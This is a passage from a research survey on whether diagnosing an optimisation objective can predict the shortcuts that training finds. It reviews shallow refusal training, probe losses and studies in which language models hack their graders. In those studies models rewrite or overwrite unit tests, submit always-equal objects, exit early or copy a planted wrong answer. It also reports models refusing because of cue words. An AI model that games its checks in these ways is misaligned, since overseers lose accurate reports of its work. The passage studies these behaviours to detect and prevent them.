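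The trained model also differed from the original throughout the response, much as Sun and colleagues found. The comparison with the untrained model suggests that the instructions caused much of the later difference. Ma and colleagues describe their own defence as "shallow by construction". Training through reasoning can therefore spread the change over more tokens, but how far depends on what the reward covers.

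Written reasoning could also rest on superficial cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that reasoning models can learn to refuse because of words such as "vulnerability" and "exploit", which are common in safety training data but also appear in harmless questions. Such simple cues may lower the loss so quickly that little gradient is left for learning what a request means. The paper supports this with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) used causal interventions to trace weak refusals to alignment without deep reasoning.

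### A thin layer over earlier abilities

Qi and colleagues relate their finding to the earlier *superficial alignment hypothesis* of 2023, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use. Their experiment with base models fits this hypothesis well, since a few words were enough to make the models refuse, though nobody had trained them to.

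*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to RLHF. It cites research finding that reinforcement learning changed how often reasoning models used their existing abilities but did not add new ones. From this, it infers by analogy that safety training makes existing refusal patterns more frequent but leaves the ability to write harmful content intact.

There is also evidence that models internally distinguish harmful from harmless content well past the first few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at different points in a response and examined the models' internal activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was clearer further into the response. Activations at the response's own tokens separated the two much less clearly.

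A model can therefore carry information about harm long after its opening words, even if that information has little effect on what it writes next. The result doesn't show whether the information came from safety training or was already in the base model. In either case, training for recovery may be able to use it, which could help explain why 256 harmful requests were enough to change Llama-2's behaviour so much.

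## Does knowing the mechanism predict the shortcut?

There are at least three published explanations for why a model's refusals depend on the first few words of its response, and each fits the measurements its authors had. Fitting an explanation to a known result is fairly easy, but a developer about to train a model needs to know in advance what will go wrong and what to change.

A *mechanistic diagnosis* explains how a failure comes about. It can be based on the objective (which solutions pass the check and which way the gradient pushes the model), the training dynamics (what becomes more or less common during training), or the model's internals, such as its activations. Researchers can study the objective before training starts, but they usually need a model that is at least partly trained to study the dynamics or internals.

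### A standard for prediction

A diagnosis predicts a shortcut if someone states it before the training run, names the shortcut precisely enough that the results could prove the prediction wrong, and says which repair will work.

For the leap-year function that mishandled the year 2000, a specific prediction is that the search will delete the branch for years ending in 00, and that a test of 1900 will stop it. This also implies that a test of 2400 shouldn't help, because the function gets 2400 right without the branch. Predicting only that the search will overfit the tests doesn't identify the edit or how to prevent it.

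A diagnosis should also be judged by the repair it implies, because rival diagnoses often predict the same shortcut. For example, two groups explained the saw-toothed undersides of 3D-printed parts differently, and either explanation could have predicted the teeth. But the explanations imply different repairs. The optimizer should start with a larger mask if the teeth are torn supports, but it needs a convex surface penalty if they come from a non-convex one.

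### What the check gives away

For many checks, an hour with pencil and paper would have revealed the shortcut. The topological loss sends its gradient only to critical pixels, so once a one-pixel bridge crosses a gap, the loss stops driving the model to fill it. A finite-element grid lets two solid elements rotate freely about a shared corner. A correct map holds too little information to reconstruct a roof, so a model can convert an aerial photo to a map and back perfectly only by hiding a signal in the map. The gradient of a fuzzy implication can be larger for the premise than for the conclusion. A judge that only compares labels accepts a list of examples, and a program that only looks for tags accepts them with nothing useful in between.

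Other explanations came only after the failure. Researchers identified the role of non-convex surface energy after seeing the teeth, and the concentration of gradients on early tokens after seeing how fragile refusals were. The cycle loss gave Utz and colleagues no indication that their generator would leave nuclei out of its microscope images and hide a copy of them.

People can fail to predict a shortcut even when it is foreseeable. Helff and colleagues called their train-puzzle judge "perfect" in 2025 and reported a year later that models were passing it with lists. GenProg's developers did foresee repairs that delete useful code, but they overestimated the tests they added to prevent them. Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to a single deletion.

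We also can't predict how often optimizers will take a shortcut by analyzing the check. Trained networks don't always draw one-pixel bridges, and many models never listed the examples in the train puzzles, although the judge would have accepted a list from any of them.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method that aims to tell from a language model's activations, without labelled answers, whether the model represents a statement as true. It is an especially clear example of the gap between what a check permits and what training finds.

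For each yes-or-no question q, the method makes two versions of the text. One, x⁺, ends with the answer "yes", and the other, x⁻, ends with "no". A small *probe* reads the model's activations for each version and gives a number p between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the version is true. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

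The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The right-hand term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The structural constraint requires the answers to behave like truth values, with the aim of making them reflect the model's knowledge.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy this loss. Let h(q) be any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Now define a probe by:

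p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The left-hand term becomes [h(q) − h(q)]², which is zero. One of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0, so the other term is zero too. The method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get the probe's answer, which is h(q). The probe therefore has a perfect score, but its answer indicates only whether the question mentions bananas.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign a 1 or a 0 to each of 1,000 questions, and each corresponds to a function with zero loss. The correct answers are one of these assignments.

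The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will learn, because that depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added one of two random words, "banana" or "shed", to texts that asked about the sentiment of a film review, and the trained probes tended to detect the word instead of the sentiment. They could name this shortcut in advance only because they had planted it. The proof applies equally to earlier runs by Burns and colleagues, who had used the same loss on ten ordinary sets of questions and found answers that were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

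Analysis of the objective showed that shortcuts exist and that no amount of further training on the same loss would rule them out. Predicting which shortcut a probe would find requires knowing how prominent each feature is, and the loss contains no information about that.

### What training makes more common

Theories of training dynamics try to supply what the objective leaves out. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology. A *trait* is any property of an answer that can be scored, such as agreeing with the user. Let s be an answer's trait score and ω the factor by which one training update multiplies its probability. The change in the average trait is then:

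ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the *Price equation*. The covariance measures whether the answers that gained probability tend to have the trait. The second term measures changes in the answers' scores. It is zero for any trait that can be determined from the text alone, because the same answer always has the same score.

Suppose an update doubles the probability of every passing answer from the model that initially gives honest correct answers 2% of the time, passing fakes 6% of the time and failing answers otherwise. The trait is being a fake, so the covariance is 0.06 × 2 − 0.06 = 0.06, which matches the rise in fakes from 6% to 12%.

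Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a user, which was correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned a reward. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Over 100 updates, the sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

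That match is less impressive as a forecast than it may sound, because the researchers needed the model's probabilities after the update to calculate ω. The equation therefore accounts for a change that has already happened. A forecast would have to estimate ω from the rewards. If each answer gained probability in proportion to its reward, the fakes in the example would gain three times as much as the honest answers. But answers share the network's weights, so real updates don't follow that rule exactly. Somebody also has to define the trait before it can be scored, which rules out scoring a shortcut nobody has thought of.

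The equation does make one firm prediction, which is that a trait can't spread if no answer shows it. Soubki and colleagues saw this in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each.

### Shortcuts that training never reached

A small experiment from July 2026 showed this limit by accident. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the total obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never used the bug, because it never happened to produce that answer. Someone looking only at the objective would have expected the model to use it, since adding all the numbers is no harder than adding and subtracting them.

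The researcher then made the shortcut easier to find. The prompt displayed the wrong total as "a previous attempt", an example showed the model copying it, and the sums grew to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model copied the wrong total every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

In a further run, the checker also required at least four lines of working but did not check whether they were right. The researcher expected the model to write fake working that ended in the copied number, but this never became common. Instead, the model did the sums, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

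Both expectations were wrong, even though they came from a correct reading of the check. The evidence comes from single runs of one very small model, but it supports measuring how hard an edit is by what the optimizer has to do to make it. For reinforcement learning, much of that difficulty is the number of attempts before a shortcut first turns up.

Developers can therefore forecast the shortcut with little effort by reading the model's answers before training. In the LeetCode experiment, the model exploited a loophole in the grading, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before training. A developer who checked 1,000 answers would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one such attempt, and one who checked 5,000 would have had a 99% chance. Reading the answers can reveal the shortcut, but not how fast it will spread or which repair will work.

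### Varied training and scarce rewards

How far a habit spreads may depend on how many tasks it helps with. Suppose a training run has 10,000 answers. In 1% of them the model reasons about how the grader works, and in the rest it uses a habit specific to that kind of task. With one kind of task, the task-specific habit gets 9,900 rounds of practice and reasoning about the grader gets 100. With 100 kinds of task, each task-specific habit gets only 99, while reasoning about the grader still gets 100 if what the model learns about graders on one task carries over to the others. If such reasoning started out ten times rarer, it would take about ten times as many kinds of task for it to get as much practice as each task-specific habit.

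*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically and calls the general habit *reward-seeking*. In simulations, training on more environments could make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The model assumes that reward-seeking succeeds more often on average than local habits and carries over at least as well. It also assumes that practice at one doesn't improve the other, which the author calls probably unrealistic. A reader objected that the analysis should account for the effort of reasoning about the grader, because training wouldn't favour that reasoning if it only added effort on top of skills the trained model needs anyway.

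*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers verified the framework on several training pipelines and models.

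The idea also fits both the train puzzles, where one trick worked every time and spread, and Zhang's leaky tests, where no single trick did.

Evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too narrow or too short to produce it, which would fit the theory, or the effect may be specific to o3.

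Even if the prediction about variety holds, it falls short of the standard because it doesn't identify which shortcut a model will take. A model that cares about its grader might delete code, list examples or leave its tags empty. The only fix that follows directly from the prediction is to train on fewer kinds of task, which few developers would accept.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested a narrower claim about dynamics. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. Hacking came, went and returned:

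1. For about ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but with assertions that the model's own code then failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with harmless print statements, and this soon dominated.

The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. Wu and Tang argued that the models returned to hacking because honest work earned too little reward. If so, easier problems should prevent the return. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could count in each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

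This comes closer to the standard than anything in the general theories. The diagnosis implied a repair, and when new runs tested it, it worked for one model and failed for the other in the way the diagnosis would suggest. Identifying the shortcut required no theory, because the models were already attempting it at the first step.

### Early indicators that rank better than they measure

Some shortcuts are too rare at first for a developer to see. EleutherAI tried to estimate the chance of such an exploit before it became common. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 14 kinds of coding exploit, saving checkpoints during training, and tested the model on ten other kinds.

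To estimate a tiny probability, they started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit and let it continue. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

estimated rate = average of E × p(opening) / q(opening)

E is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise. p is the opening's probability under the model being studied, and q is its probability under the model that supplied it, a copy of GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned to produce exploits without any reasoning. This *importance sampling* is accurate if the openings include the ones that most often lead to exploits.

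The estimates became reasonable only once exploits were already easy to observe. For the earliest version, the estimate was 3 exploits per billion answers, while direct counting gave 2.9 per 10,000. For a run of 10,000 answers, a developer would have expected 0.00003 exploits based on the estimate and about three based on the count.

The reason is that the model wrote most of the early exploits by accident, while working normally on code that happened to fool the checker. The openings all reasoned about cheating, but 35 of the 56 exploits that the researchers examined at the third of eight checkpoints had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By a later checkpoint, only 17% lacked such words.

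The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers used the estimates' slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploits would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that an exploit that emerged was ranked above one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.90 with the shortest stretch of training and 1.00 with a slightly longer one. Predictions based on openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no better than chance.

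A perfect score is weaker evidence here than usual. The exploit emerged in six cases and not in the other ten, but eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so only 12 of the 60 possible pairs compare exploits within the model that had. The researchers call the task too easy, and they used supervised fine-tuning, so the method still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

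### A learned precursor to reward hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning sign in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests and three known ways to cheat: an object that compares as equal to anything, a command that exits the program early, and a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They used a complete set of tests, which the model never trained on, to check which answers were correct. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests and failed more than 90% of the complete set.

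The researchers showed each saved version of the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited the tests. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of solutions for which all three replies earned at least 4.

The three abilities appeared one after another. At around step 27 the model became able to judge correctness, at step 47 to predict what the tests would accept, and at step 103 to explain the exploit. Hacking reached 25% of answers, the researchers' threshold for sustained hacking, at step 164. The combined score had passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier.

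Two quantities that both rise during training will always seem related, so Beigi and colleagues checked whether the score added anything to the current rate of hacking. The table shows the rate 20 steps later, for 200 saved versions from before the onset:

| Hacking now | Low warning score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

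A model that rarely hacked but had a high score was more likely to be hacking soon than one that hacked fairly often but had a low score, so counting hacks alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

The score can also indicate which shortcut the model will use next. At step 180, the researchers made copies of the model and blocked two of the three ways to cheat in each. The remaining one then accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

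The warning comes early and can be specific, but it depends on already knowing the exploits. Someone had to collect the hacked solutions in the fixed set, and the three kinds of cheating were included deliberately. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, although they found the same order with nearby values.

This sequence, in which the model understands the exploit before it hacks, conflicts less with EleutherAI's accidental exploits than it seems to, because understanding came before sustained hacking but after the first hacks. In one of Beigi and colleagues' own examples, the model was already submitting an object that equals anything at step 40, and it believed this was a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that the answer didn't solve the problem but would pass.

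### Reading the activations

Both groups also looked inside the model. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the activations that corresponded to the three abilities, and the abilities appeared along these directions a few steps before they appeared in the replies. But they computed the directions from the model at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun. A developer watching the run at step 96 would not have had them, unless directions from an earlier run also worked on this one.

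Wu and Tang avoided that problem. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, with each pair differing only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations across 60 of the pairs. This *shortcut direction* exists before training starts and hardly changed during training. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical.

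During training, answers that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction, which separated them from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. However, the score rose at the same time as hacking rather than earlier, so it detects the shortcut but doesn't predict it.

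Whether such a detector is worth having depends on the alternatives. In the July 2026 arithmetic experiment, a linear probe on the activations identified copied answers with an AUC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified all of them and needed no access to the model. A probe on the activations just before the answer began, when a warning would have been useful, had an AUC of 0.565. The experimenter concluded that probes add little when a program can verify the answer.

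The same objection applies to Wu and Tang's test bed, where a program can easily detect that an answer has overwritten the test function. It applies less to ordinary software, where cheating is harder to recognise. A probe can also be useful without being a good detector. The one in the LeetCode loophole experiment was fairly inaccurate, but it was still useful for setting penalties.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

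*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change it. Researchers at the time located facts by *causal tracing*. They scrambled the name "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations at one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. The layers with the largest recovery seemed to store the fact, and editing methods rewrote the weights there.

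Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between tracing results and how well edits worked. Edits often worked just as well at layers that tracing had not identified, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing may still correctly describe how the model recalls a fact, but it doesn't show where a change to the weights will take effect.

Results on reward hacking show a milder version of this gap. When Beigi and colleagues removed their three directions from the activations, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Coding accuracy outside the tests fell only from 61% to 59%. The directions therefore play a part in hacking. But removing them also made partly correct solutions less common and ordinary failures more common, and the researchers don't recommend it as a fix.

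Switching the reward to the complete tests did reduce hacking, from 40% to 3%. The warning score, which measured what the model could do rather than what it did, stayed at about 0.73 throughout, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the repair had failed. The developer would have been partly right, because when the weak tests returned after 80 steps, sustained hacking came back in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

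Wu and Tang went straight from their diagnosis to a repair. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer with an above-average shortcut score:

new reward = reward − 2 × max(z, 0)

Here z is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above its group's average. They report that this penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction while the model writes, because the penalty changes what the model learns.

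Timing seems to matter under this formula, because the penalty for each hack shrinks as hacks become more common. A successful hack earns 3.5 before the penalty, and honest code that runs but fails a test earns 0.5. For simplicity, this example assumes that all hacks have the same shortcut score and all other answers share a lower one. If one answer in eight is a hack, z is 2.65 and the hack's final reward is −1.8. If half are hacks, z is 1 and each hack's final reward is 1.5, still more than an honest failure earns. Under these assumptions, the penalty makes hacking worse than failing only while hacks are less than about 31% of the group.

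Wu and Tang also point out that removing write access to the tests is generally simpler than any of this. A developer can find that fix by looking at the check, without knowing anything about the model's internals. The penalty would matter more for loopholes that a developer can't simply close.

A diagnosis sometimes leads to the right repair. Lyu and colleagues predicted that training a model to recover near the start of a response would leave it weak later in the response. It did, and training the model to recover throughout the response removed most of the weakness. This result meets all three parts of the standard, although the weakness was left over from an earlier repair, not an entirely new shortcut.

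A repair sometimes works even when nobody has established why the problem occurs, so someone who only wants to fix it may not need to understand the cause. Qian removed the teeth from 3D-printed parts with a wider filter, though nobody has settled whether the teeth come from torn supports or from the surface penalty. Training models to recover makes their refusals more robust, whichever account of shallow training is right.

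Defenders of diagnosis reasonably reply that a failed repair is also evidence. When Allaire and colleagues first simulated the printer, flat overhangs remained, which pointed to the fault in their model. With better tests, GenProg produced no patches at all, which showed that weak tests were only part of the problem.

The reply works best when the diagnosis implies a definite result. Takemura and Inoue added a digit sum that removed every shortcut their formula counts. If those shortcuts had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. It rose for NeurASP but not for Semantic Loss, so the errors with Semantic Loss must have had another cause.
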